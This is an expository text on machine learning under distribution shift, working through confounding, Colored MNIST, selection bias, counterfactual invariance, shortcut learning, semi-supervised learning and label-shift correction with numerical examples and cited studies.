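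Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues produced one in a simulation with a similar structure. Ordinary regression learned the wrong sign, and so did three methods designed for data from several environments.

There is nothing special about −1.4. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, derive a formula for the best linear predictor when a hidden confounder affects both x and y. With a variance of v for severity, the formula for the hospitals becomes

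slope = 1 − 3v/(v + 1)

| Variance of severity | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best slope | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.4 | close to −2 |

The drug's effect is +1 throughout. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues also point out that a standard correction for covariate shift does not help. It gives more weight to training cases whose inputs are common in the new environment. This changes how much each dose counts, but the average score at each dose still comes from the old hospitals.

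The slope also changes if the distribution of severity stays the same and only the dosing changes. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) analyses models in which the hidden confounding is fixed and each environment adds its own independent variation to x. If hospitals add random variation of variance M to the doses, the paper's formula gives a best slope of 1 − 12/(5 + M). This is −1.4 with no added variation, 0 when M is 7, and approaches the true effect of +1 as M grows.

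Whether to use the causal slope or the pooled slope depends on which of these changes occurs. Bellot and van der Schaar show with simulated data that each slope predicts better under some shifts. We can see why in the hospital example by comparing the expected squared error of two predictors, x and −1.4x.

| Where the predictor is used | Error of x | Error of −1.4x |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals like those in training | 36 | 7.2 |
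| A new hospital where severity is 3 | 81 | 9 |
| Hospitals that assign the same range of doses by lottery | 36 | 64.8 |

As long as doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, a high dose indicates a severe case. Unlike the causal slope, the pooled slope reflects this, so it predicts far better, even in a hospital with unusually severe cases. If a lottery sets the dose, the dose no longer indicates severity, and the causal slope predicts better. A forecaster who expects the mix of patients to change, but not the doctors' habits, would therefore do better with the pooled slope, even though it has the wrong sign for the effect of the dose.

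Choosing the best slope for a given amount of random dosing requires knowing the true effect and the strength of the confounding, and training data often determine neither. The pooled hospital records alone are equally consistent with the explanation above and with one in which the drug is harmful, with an effect of −1.4, and severity plays no part. If doses then became almost entirely random, the best slope would be about +1 in the first case and −1.4 in the second.

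Kostin and colleagues handle this by taking the worst case over both the possible shifts and all the models that fit the training data. The lowest worst-case error is the best that any method could guarantee. They prove that existing robust methods do not achieve this error in the linear setting they study. In tests on gene expression data, those methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from environments absent from training.

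### Why more data from the same mixture does not help

Suppose the ice-cream seller pools 1,000 days of records from each town. Of the 2,000 days, 620 have shorts, and 302 of those also have ice cream, so the pooled estimate is 0.487. This is too low for the south (0.544) and much too high for the north (0.335).

In general, ordinary training on pooled data tends towards

p_pool(y|x) = Σ p(e|x) p_e(y|x)

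with the sum running over environments e. The weight p(e|x) is the share of the training cases with input x that come from environment e. For shorts it is 450/620 for the south and 170/620 for the north. The south counts for more, even though it supplied only half the days, because people there wear shorts more often.

Collecting data on more days from the two towns makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the value it approaches. Going from 2,000 days to two million reduces the standard error of the shorts estimate from about 0.02 to about 0.0006, but the estimate is still 0.487, which is off by 0.152 for the north.

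Adding records from more towns would change the weights and therefore the answer. But a model that receives only x gives one answer for each x, and no single answer is right for both towns. The pooled model is wrong in the two towns that supplied all its data, though it would be exactly right in a third town where 30% of days are sunny, the same share as in the pooled records.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the general reason, which is that the risk is linear in the distribution p(x,y). A weighted sum of the risks in several environments therefore equals the risk in a mixture of those environments. Minimising the pooled loss finds the best predictor for that mixture, even if the training data cover every possible intervention on x. If nearly all the cases come from environments where a misleading input predicts y, ordinary training will use that input,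 however it relates to y in the few remaining cases.

Bellot and van der Schaar deliberately hid a cause from their models. They used five studies of patients with heart failure to predict who would survive for three years, and removed age from the records because it was related both to survival and to inputs such as blood pressure and body mass index. They then trained on four studies at a time and tested on the fifth. Models trained in the ordinary way were 93.2% accurate on the training studies and 75.4% accurate on the held-out ones. Age may not account for the whole drop, since the studies could differ in other ways and some of the gap may be overfitting, but pooling four studies did not prevent the drop.

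### What recording the cause or the environment would change

If the seller recorded the weather, the model would learn that p(ice cream) is 0.6 on sunny days and 0.1 on others, and that shorts add no information once the weather is known. These figures hold in both towns and in any town with a different share of sunny days. They would not cover weather that never occurred in the records, such as snow.

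Recording only the town is less useful. A model given the town can learn the best possible predictions from shorts in each place, which are 0.544 and 0.191 in the south and 0.335 and 0.112 in the north. In the drug example, a model given the hospital would find the correct slope of +1. But neither model has records from a new town or hospital, so it would need other information about the new place.

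The inputs can sometimes supply this. In their simulation, Reddy and colleagues gave the regression summaries of x from each environment, such as its mean and standard deviation, and it recovered the right sign. This would work perfectly for the hospitals, because a hospital's average dose m equals its severity, so y = x − 3m. A new hospital's dose records would be enough to make predictions, even with no recovery scores. However, this relies on doctors at every hospital following the same dosing rule. If those at the new hospital gave every patient two extra units, the average dose would exceed severity by 2 and every prediction would be too low by 6.

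Reddy and colleagues argue more generally that, under hidden confounding, a model should learn the relationship specific to each environment. They support this with a formula in which the information that predictions carry about y equals the information x carries about y within environments, minus the information the model fails to use.

The formula cannot hold in general. Suppose one town is always sunny, another never is, each supplies half the data, and shorts have only a negligible effect on ice cream. Within each town, shorts carry almost no information about ice cream. When the towns are pooled, however, the probabilities are again about 0.544 and 0.191, so shorts do help predict ice cream. The advice is still sound here, because anyone who knows the town can predict 0.6 or 0.1 and ignore the shorts.

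Another approach keeps u hidden but corrects for its new distribution. If p(x|u) and p(y|x,u) are the same everywhere, Bayes' rule gives

p_new(u|x) ∝ p_old(u|x) × p_new(u)/p_old(u)

In the south, given shorts, the weights for sun and no sun are 8/9 and 1/9. In the north, sunny days are 0.2 times as common and days without sun are 1.8 times as common, so the weights become proportional to 1.6/9 and 1.8/9, which normalize to 8/17 and 9/17. The prediction is 8/17 × 0.6 + 9/17 × 0.1 ≈ 0.335, which is the correct northern figure.

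This calculation uses p(u|x) and p(y|x,u), and records of shorts and ice cream alone do not determine either. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the hidden groups approximately with one extra source of information, either a proxy for u or unlabelled data from several environments alongside labelled data from one. The method then estimates p_new(u) from the new environment's inputs and adjusts the weights as above.

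Their guarantee requires that the new environment contain no value of u that was absent in training and that, for each value of u, some input make that value more likely than not. The southern town meets the second condition, since the chance of sun is 89% on days with shorts and the chance of no sun is 82% on days without them. The northern town does not, because the chance of sun is only 47% even on days with shorts. The bound on the error shrinks to zero as the probabilities in the second condition approach 1. Prashant and colleagues argue that these probabilities will usually be close to 1 when x has many informative components, because a person's shorts, sunglasses and sun cream together leave less doubt about the weather than shorts alone.

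## Spurious correlations from effects of the outcome and from selection

Recording the weather would fix the ice-cream seller's model, because the weather was the missing cause. But a model can have every cause of y among its inputs and still learn a p(y|x) that fails elsewhere. This happens if x also contains effects of y, or if a case's chance of entering the data depended on y.

### When an effect of y is among the inputs

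If a model estimates a farm's yield partly from the number of lorry loads, which is an effect of the yield, its estimates will be wrong where lorries are bigger. In general, if the mechanism that produces an effect d of y differs between environments E, then d is a collider on the path y → d ← E, and a model that uses d as an input opens that path.

An effect can also mislead when its own mechanism stays fixed, if the noise in y changes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with one cause x₁ and one effect x₂:

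x₁ := noise with variance v

y := x₁ + noise with variance v

x₂ := y + noise with variance 1

The best prediction of y from both inputs is (x₁ + v·x₂)/(1 + v), so the best weights depend on v. Suppose half the training data have v = 10 and half have v = 20. Then the cause, x₁, predicts y poorly, while x₂ measures y quite precisely, and pooled training gives x₂ a weight of 15/16. The pooled model's expected squared error is below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for a model that uses only x₁. In a new environment with v = 0.1, the pooled model's error is still 0.88, while the error from using x₁ alone is 0.1.

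### Colored MNIST

The best-known demonstration of this problem is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a provisional label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is y, the label to predict.
3. Colour the digit red if y is 1 and green if y is 0, but swap the colours with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

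The digit's shape is visible in every image and is the only cause of the label y apart from chance. Colour is an effect of y, and only the mechanism that produces colour differs between environments. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%, but only 10% of the time at test.

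Once y is known, shape and colour are independent. Since the two labels are about equally common, a predictor can simply add up the evidence from each feature in log odds:

shape: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

colour: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

If shape and colour indicate the same label, that label has a probability of 0.94. If they conflict, the label that matches the colour has a probability of 0.65. The most accurate predictor for the pooled training data therefore always follows colour. It is right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test.

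The table gives the true probability that y is 1 for an image of a digit from 5 to 9.

| Environment | Red digit | Green digit |
|---|---|---|
| Training, colours swapped 20% of the time | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Training, colours swapped 10% of the time | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Test, colours swapped 90% of the time | 0.25 | 0.96 |

When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on this task with ERM, it scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. No rule based on shape and colour can beat 85% in training, so the network must have memorised some of the images. Its test score is a little above the 10% it would get by following colour alone, as one would expect if it followed shape in about a ninth of the cases where shape and colour conflict. A network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.0% at test, close to the limit of 75%, so shape was not too hard to learn.

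ERM did roughly what it is meant to do here, since colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training data. With less label noise, so that step 2 flipped fewer than 15% of labels, shape would be more reliable than colour, and the most accurate predictor would follow shape whenever the two conflicted.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern in text. They flipped 20% of the labels on Amazon book reviews, then inserted marker words that agreed with the label in 70% of the reviews in one training environment and 90% in the other. A classifier trained with ERM was 81.4% accurate on similar reviews but only 11.7% accurate when the markers always disagreed with the label. As they flipped more labels, ERM relied more on the markers.

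They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies, though they resampled the data to control its strength and reversed it at test. ERM relies more on gender when the rest of the text gives less information about which of two jobs a person has. It averaged 28.3% at test for five pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for five pairs of very different ones, such as rapper and nurse.

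### When selection depends on the outcome

Write S = 1 if a case gets into the training data. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, S=1) = p(y|x) × p(S=1 | x, y) / p(S=1 | x)

If selection depends only on x, the fraction equals 1 and the sample has the right p(y|x), so the receptionist who admitted patients on the basis of fever did not bias the estimate. If selection also depends on y, p(y|x) in the sample differs from p(y|x) in the population. S is then an effect of y, and training only on selected cases means conditioning on S, even though it would not be listed among the inputs.

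*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but among horror films, only the excellent ones do. As a milder numerical example, suppose there are 1,000 films and quality is unrelated to genre.

| | All films | Films with at least 100 reviews |
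|---|---|---|
| Good horror | 250 | 200 |
| Bad horror | 250 | 50 |
| Good romantic comedy | 250 | 200 |
| Bad romantic comedy | 250 | 200 |

Among all films, half of each genre are good. In the dataset, 80% of the horror films are good (200 of 250), compared with 50% of the romantic comedies (200 of 400). The number of reviews is a collider, since genre and quality both affect it, so selecting on it creates a spurious correlation between horror and quality. A model trained on this dataset and then used on all films would overestimate the probability that a horror film is good.

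Adding the causes of quality to the inputs would not solve this. Suppose that a horror film's script and cast give it an even chance of being good. Among films with at least 100 reviews, the probability that such a film is good is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Selection adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log odds for every horror film, whatever its script and cast, and nothing for a romantic comedy. The error would disappear only if the recorded causes determined quality completely. Anyone who knew the selection rates could subtract the 1.39, but the rates can't be worked out from the dataset because it leaves out the obscure films.

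Arjovsky and colleagues also blame selection for the classifier that fails on cows at the beach, because people take most of their pictures of cows in pastures. Grunenwald and colleagues imitated selection by choosing which texts to keep, so that a feature of the text matched the label in 70% and 90% of the training examples. They then tested on examples where the feature never matched the label. ERM's accuracy at telling thrillers from romances fell from 79.4% to 20.9%. Its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell only from 92.6% to 75.6%, probably because an article's words are strong evidence of its topic.

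### Counterfactual invariance

One response to these failures is to name the feature that should not matter and require the model to ignore it. Suppose that a model predicts a reviewer's star rating from the text of a film review, and that the film's genre z should make no difference. Write x(z) for the text as it would have been if the genre had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to z if

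f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for all z and z′

Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant", for example, should not change the predicted rating.

Nobody can observe the same review written about a film of another genre, so researchers cannot check directly from ordinary data whether a model meets this definition. Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy and that researchers can test if they have recorded z. Such a predictor uses only w, the part of x that z does not affect, and the condition depends on how w and z are connected.

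| Situation | Path between w and z | Predictions must be independent of z |
|---|---|---|
| y causes x, and a hidden cause u links y and z | w ← y ← u → z | among cases with the same y |
| x causes y, and a hidden cause u links y and z | w → y ← u → z | overall |
| x causes y, and selection depends on y and z | w → y → S ← z | among cases with the same y |

The reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the star-rating task belongs in the top row, where knowing y blocks the path. The task of predicting whether readers will vote a review helpful belongs in one of the other rows, because the text causes the votes. If a hidden cause links the votes to z, y is a collider, and the path is blocked unless we condition on y. If selection links them, the path is open because the data are already conditioned on S, but knowing y blocks it. This last case also requires that the parts of x affected by z contain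 no further information about y.

Applying the wrong condition can make a predictor worse. Suppose that y causes x, and that y and z each take two values and agree in 70% of cases. A perfect predictor then predicts y = 1 for 70% of cases with z = 1 and for 30% of cases with z = 0, so its predictions are not independent of z overall. Forcing them to be independent would make the predictor wrong in at least 20% of cases. It would also make any useful predictor depend on z, which the condition was meant to prevent, because a predictor that depends only on y can satisfy the condition only by always giving the same prediction.

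Veitch and colleagues saw something similar when they trained language models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one task, the model predicted from a review whether the product was clothing. Here y causes x, because the kind of product affects what people write. Penalising overall dependence on sentiment made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives, while the penalty that matches this causal direction made it less sensitive. In another task, the model predicted helpfulness votes. Ordinary training did worse than chance when the link between sentiment and votes reversed, and penalising overall dependence gave the most robust results.

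Whether x causes y or y causes x is not always obvious. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss both views of handwritten digits. If y is the digit the writer had in mind, it causes the pixels, but if y is a label someone assigned after looking at the image, the pixels cause it.

Under further assumptions, the counterfactually invariant predictor that performs best in training also performs best among such predictors in a new environment, but only if p(y) stays the same and the environments differ only in the hidden cause or the selection. A predictor that ignores z may also discard useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment has to ignore this extra detail, even if it helps predict helpfulness in every environment.

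Ignoring z is the wrong remedy if z is a cause of y. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) discusses diagnosing a thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram. A high body mass index can contribute to the disease and also affects the electrocardiogram directly. If the new population is heavier, p(disease | electrocardiogram) changes, but p(disease | electrocardiogram, body mass index) does not, so the model should use body mass index as an input. In one simulation, 40% of the training cases had the extra cause. Once that share rose above 80%, a model that did not use the extra cause as an input did worse than chance, while a model that did remained as accurate as possible. But when the extra variable was only spuriously related to the disease, including it could make the model less robust. Blaas and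 colleagues add that a fixed p(y) is often unrealistic in medicine, since diseases such as heart disease are more common in older populations.

### Why training prefers shortcuts

If Colored MNIST had no flipped labels, shape would determine y exactly and the best training predictor would ignore colour. Yet even in such cases, networks often rely on features like colour, which researchers call shortcuts.

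Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this can happen even in a linear model. The label y was +1 or −1, and each example had 300 inputs. One input was the label itself, another was a shortcut equal to 10 or −10, and the rest were noise. The shortcut's sign matched the label in 90% of the training examples. The model was 100% accurate on its 1,000 training examples but less than 40% accurate on new examples in which the shortcut's sign matched the label only 10% of the time.

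The shortcut had an early advantage because of its size. If all the weights start at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times that weight's input. This average is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the input that equals the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for when a network learns a spurious feature faster than the intended one.

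The model still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 passes through the data, which an early lead alone doesn't explain. Many sets of weights fit the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent on log loss tends towards the smallest weights that keep every example at least a fixed distance, or margin, on the correct side of the boundary. A small weight on the large shortcut input is enough for 90% of the examples, and the model can memorise the rest by putting small weights on the noise inputs. Puli and colleagues proved that this takes less total weight than relying mainly on the input that equals the label, if the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. They also designed loss functions that favour equal margins on all examples, which reduced the problem in several vision and language tasks.

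Margins are only part of the explanation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows theoretically that shortcuts can dominate a network's output even when training controls the margins.

A shortcut can also prevent a network from learning the real pattern. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies labels that depend on whether two inputs have the same sign or opposite signs. Neither input predicts the label alone, so a network has to learn the combination. A third input is a shortcut that matches the label in typical examples and fails only in rare exceptions. The network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the typical examples confidently, they have almost no influence on its weights, and the exceptions are too rare to make up for this. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove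 that if the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy on typical examples approaches 100% and accuracy on exceptions approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. This holds even with enough data to learn the real pattern if the shortcut were absent. In simulations where exceptions were more common, networks eventually learned the pattern, but part of each network continued to use the shortcut.

How much a model relies on a spurious feature also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, which tends to learn the most prominent feature first, with Muon, a newer method that learns features more evenly. The models had to recognise digits in images where an extra pixel revealed the label during training. Gradient descent relied less on the pixel than Muon did when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then more prominent, but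 Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

The amount of data can decide which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for N examples is

bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule

They tested this idea on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape determines the label and colour agrees with it 75% of the time. Each label takes about 0.81 bits to describe given the colour and none given the shape, but the rule for reading shapes is longer. If that rule took 1,000 more bits, using shape would give the shorter total description beyond about 1,230 images. Networks did use colour when trained on few images and shape when trained on many. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed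 switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

More data can also have the opposite effect. In another version, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, and colour matched the label in one environment and its opposite in the other. The environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. But a strip of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorised the patterns could identify the environment and then predict the label from colour without error. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but switched to the patterns when trained on more images from the same two environments. The patterns would not help in a new environment that had different ones.

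## What unlabelled inputs reveal about p(y|x)

Outcomes are often much harder to record than inputs. A clinic can take every patient's temperature but may test only a few for flu. A newly installed model receives inputs from its first day, but the outcomes may take months to arrive. It would therefore be useful if we could estimate p(y|x) from unlabelled inputs, which have no recorded outcomes.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

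Unlabelled inputs alone provide no information about p(y|x). Since p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x), any p(y|x) can be combined with any p(x), so even perfect knowledge of p(x) does not rule out any p(y|x). For example, suppose a clinic never tests for flu and finds a fever in 250 of 1,000 patients. Perhaps everyone with a fever has flu and nobody else does, or perhaps everyone without a fever has flu and nobody else does. The fever readings would be the same in both cases, so p(flu | fever) could be 1 or 0.

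Labelled data from another environment don't solve the problem unless something connects the two environments. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The proof constructs two new environments that match the same labelled training data and have the same p(x), but a certain class occurs in a certain region of the inputs in only one of them. A rule that has no labels from the new environment must return the same sets in both, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. If it includes that class often enough to be reliable in the environment where the class occurs there, its sets are needlessly large in the other.

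### What an assumption can add

Assumptions about how x and y are related can change the situation completely. Suppose half of all patients have a disease (y = 1) that raises a blood measurement x. In both groups x is normal with variance 1, but its mean is 2 in patients with the disease and −2 in the others. With φ for the standard normal density, Bayes' rule gives

p(y=1|x) = φ(x − 2) / (φ(x − 2) + φ(x + 2)) = 1/(1 + exp(−4x))

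Someone who knows p(x), and that x is normal with variance 1 in each of two equally common groups, could narrow p(y|x) to this curve and its mirror image without any diagnoses. A histogram of x would have two humps, centred on −2 and 2, and no other pair of means would produce the same histogram. But it would not show which hump contains the sick patients. If they were in the lower one, p(y|x) would be the mirror image, 1/(1 + exp(4x)).

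One patient's diagnosis would be enough to name the groups correctly, unless that patient's measurement were on the wrong side of zero, which happens 2.3% of the time.

But all of this assumes that the humps correspond to the two values of y. The histogram would look the same if one hump came from men and the other from women, and the disease struck people whose measurement was far from zero in either direction. A model that used the humps as classes would then learn to predict sex rather than disease.

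### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that whether p(x) can be informative about p(y|x) depends on which variable causes the other. They relied on the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect contain no information about each other. The variables themselves can still be dependent. Wheat yield depends on dose, but we should learn nothing about how wheat responds to a dose from knowing which doses farmers use.

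If x causes y, the principle implies that p(x) carries no information about p(y|x). If y causes x, the independent parts are p(y) and p(x|y). The quantities that matter for prediction are both built from these parts:

p(x) = Σ p(x|y) p(y)

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Each may therefore carry information about the other.

The asymmetry is easiest to see when there is no noise. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) also uses this case to explain it. Suppose y causes x, with y spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x := y². The correct prediction of y is then √x. Inputs are densest near zero, where √x is steepest, and the share of inputs below any value x is also √x. Someone who knew that y was evenly spread and that x rose with y could therefore recover the whole prediction rule from the unlabelled inputs. If instead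 x causes y, with x spread evenly and y := x², the inputs can't be used to tell which rule is right, because they would be spread just as evenly if the mechanism were y := x³.

One way to make the principle precise uses K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a distribution. The distribution of a cause x and the mechanism p(y|x) share no information if

K(p(x,y)) = K(p(x)) + K(p(y|x))

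apart from a constant, so that describing them together saves nothing. No procedure can compute K in general, so this definition does not provide a test.

### Semi-supervised learning

The principle makes a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. Most such methods assume some link between p(x) and p(y|x). For example, they may assume that points in the same cluster have the same label (the cluster assumption), or that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs. These assumptions make sense for the blood measurement, because the disease creates the humps. They make less sense if x is a dose of fertiliser and y is whether the crop fails. The distribution of doses might have two humps because shops sell two sizes of bag, but the dose at which crops start to fail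 could be anywhere.

Schölkopf and colleagues therefore predicted that unlabelled inputs would help when y causes x, or when a hidden cause affects both, but not when x causes y. They tested this without new experiments, by sorting the datasets from three published comparisons by causal direction and checking where semi-supervised methods had beaten supervised ones.

| Comparison | Datasets that count as causal | Result on causal datasets | Result on anticausal or confounded datasets |
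|---|---|---|---|
| 11 semi-supervised methods against two ordinary classifiers, 8 datasets with 100 labelled points each | 1 | No significant improvement | Improvement on most |
| Self-training against its own starting point, for six classifiers on 26 datasets | 3 | No significant improvement | Improvement on several |
| A semi-supervised regression method against its ordinary version, 31 datasets | 9 | Usually little improvement (p = 0.65) | Lower error on all 7 (p = 0.016) |

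In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and then trains on its own labels. It allows a cleaner comparison than the 11 assorted methods do, because with no unlabelled inputs it reduces to the ordinary classifier.

The regression result is the strongest of the three, and those datasets were sorted before the analysis. The p-value of 0.016 is the lowest the test can give for seven datasets, and it means that all seven improved. The evidence for no benefit in the causal direction is weaker, because it comes from 13 datasets and a failure to find a significant improvement does not show that there was none. Schölkopf and colleagues also call the sorting subjective. They set aside datasets they could not classify, and counted a dataset as causal if they believed the dependence was mainly due to x causing y.

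*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) extends the test to language tasks with a decipherment experiment and a review of published results, and reports the same pattern.

### Later theory

Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, prove a version of the 2012 claim. Let θ be the unknown parameters of p(x) and ψ those of the mechanism p(y|x). If someone's initial beliefs about θ and ψ are independent, unlabelled values of a cause x change only the beliefs about θ. If the initial beliefs are dependent, unlabelled values can also change the beliefs about ψ, but only through what they reveal about θ.

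For example, let x be normal with unknown mean θ, and let y be x plus normal noise with unknown mean ψ. Suppose someone's beliefs about θ and ψ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.75. If unlimited inputs show that θ = 1, that person's best guess for ψ moves from 0 to 0.75. The inputs showed only the value of θ, and the change in the guess for ψ came from the initial belief that the two means were probably similar. In Geiger and Kern's simulations of cases where θ and ψ were unrelated, starting from linked beliefs slowed learning, and adding unlabelled inputs slowed it further.

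Many real problems have both causes and effects among the inputs, such as a patient's risk factors and symptoms. Write c for the causes and e for the effects. von Kügelgen and colleagues start from

p(y|c,e) = p(y|c) p(e|y,c) / Σ p(y′|c) p(e|y′,c)

with the sum running over the possible outcomes y′. The distribution p(c) does not appear, and under the principle it carries no information about the factors that do. Any useful information in unlabelled data must therefore be in p(e|c), the way effects vary among cases with the same causes.

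A cluster should therefore be a group of cases in which the effect depends on the cause in the same way. In one example, the effect is a different straight-line function of the cause in each class, and the cases also form two groups, one with low values of the cause and one with high values. Standard clustering methods treat these two groups as the classes and mislabel almost half of the cases. A method that looks for two lines can find the real classes.

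A method of this kind was tested on three artificial datasets and two medical ones, with 10 or 20 labelled cases and 200 unlabelled ones. It was the only method that beat ordinary logistic regression, which used no unlabelled data, on all five. On a heart disease dataset it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 71.9%, although a standard semi-supervised method reached 74.6%. Two methods that assumed a specific form for each distribution did very well on the artificial data, where that form was roughly right, but slightly worse than logistic regression on heart disease.

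Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extend the approach to more complicated graphs, including ones where an effect of y has other recorded causes. They fit a model of how the data arose and use it to generate artificial labelled examples, which help train the classifier. In their tests, this method outperformed existing semi-supervised methods on simulated and real data. However, they assume that the causal graph is known.

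### Objections to the principle

Some apparent counterexamples arise because knowing p(x) can reduce a model's average error without revealing anything about p(y|x). If a model is too simple to be right everywhere, like a straight line fitted to a curved response to fertiliser, unlabelled doses show which doses are common and therefore where the line should fit best. Unlabelled inputs can also help a network learn useful features, such as the structure of a language. Geiger and Kern suggest this is one reason experiments on text have found small gains even when x causes y.

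A more serious objection is that the principle can be false. *Causal Inference* (2025) derives a version of it from two familiar assumptions, that noise terms are independent and that each mechanism stays the same when others change. But this version implies only that changing p(x) does not change p(y|x), which is weaker than the claim that the two share no information. Suppose farmers have learned over many years which dose gives the highest yield. Their doses will cluster around the peak of the yield curve, so p(dose) contains information about where the peak is, even though assigning doses at random would not change how the wheat responds to them. von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms may have evolved together in this way.

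Hidden causes can also link p(x) to p(y|x). In the ice-cream example, if a fraction s of days are sunny, people wear shorts on a fraction 0.1 + 0.7s of all days. Anyone who knew this formula could calculate s from how often people wear shorts, and s determines p(ice cream | shorts). This is why Schölkopf and colleagues grouped confounded datasets with anticausal ones.

The principle is also hard to state precisely. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) describes it as an informal principle with several competing formal versions. *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) recommends the idea to medical researchers but warns that there is no simple way to define, test or quantify this kind of independence.

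Even if the principle holds, unlabelled effects do not always help. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) notes that the asymmetry can disappear when the effect is linear in the cause and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed. A histogram of the effect then has a single hump, whose width could come from the cause or from the noise. So causal direction is a good guide to where unlabelled inputs might help, but researchers still need some labels to check.

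### Correcting for label shift

Unlabelled inputs are more useful when we also have labelled data from an old environment and only one factor has changed. If y causes x, that factor may be p(y), as in the clinic's epidemic. This kind of change is called label shift, and we can correct for it without new labels.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but by January it flags 5% of patients. The true share is probably higher, because a model trained when a disease was rare tends to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases. The paper's method estimates the new share and uses it to correct the model.

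1. Train a classifier on half of the old labelled data.
2. On the other half, measure how often it flags people with the disease (the true positive rate) and people without it (the false positive rate).
3. Run it on the new unlabelled inputs and record the share it flags.
4. Solve for the new base rate, meaning the share of people who have the disease.
5. Retrain the model on the old data, weighting each case by how much more common its class has become.

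Step 4 works because the classifier's output depends only on x. If p(x|y) has not changed, the true and false positive rates have not changed either. Suppose that they are 0.8 and 0.1, and that the classifier flags 24% of new patients. If q is the new base rate, then

0.24 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

q = (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.2

So 20% of the new patients have the disease. If the old base rate was 10%, step 5 gives each old case with the disease a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and each case without it a weight of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89.

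With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each possible prediction i:

share of new cases predicted as i = Σ p(predicted i, class j) w(j)

The sum runs over the classes j, the probabilities on the right come from the old data, and the weight w(j) is the new frequency of class j divided by its old frequency. Solving these equations gives the weights.

The classifier does not have to be accurate. Besides label shift, the method requires only that every class in the new data also occurred in the old data and that the equations have a unique solution. With two classes, the solution is unique if the true and false positive rates differ. If they are close, the estimate is imprecise, because any error in the flagged share is divided by their difference. If both rates are treated as known and there are 1,000 new patients, the standard error of the estimated base rate is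 about 2 percentage points when the true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.1, and about 16 when they are 0.5 and 0.4.

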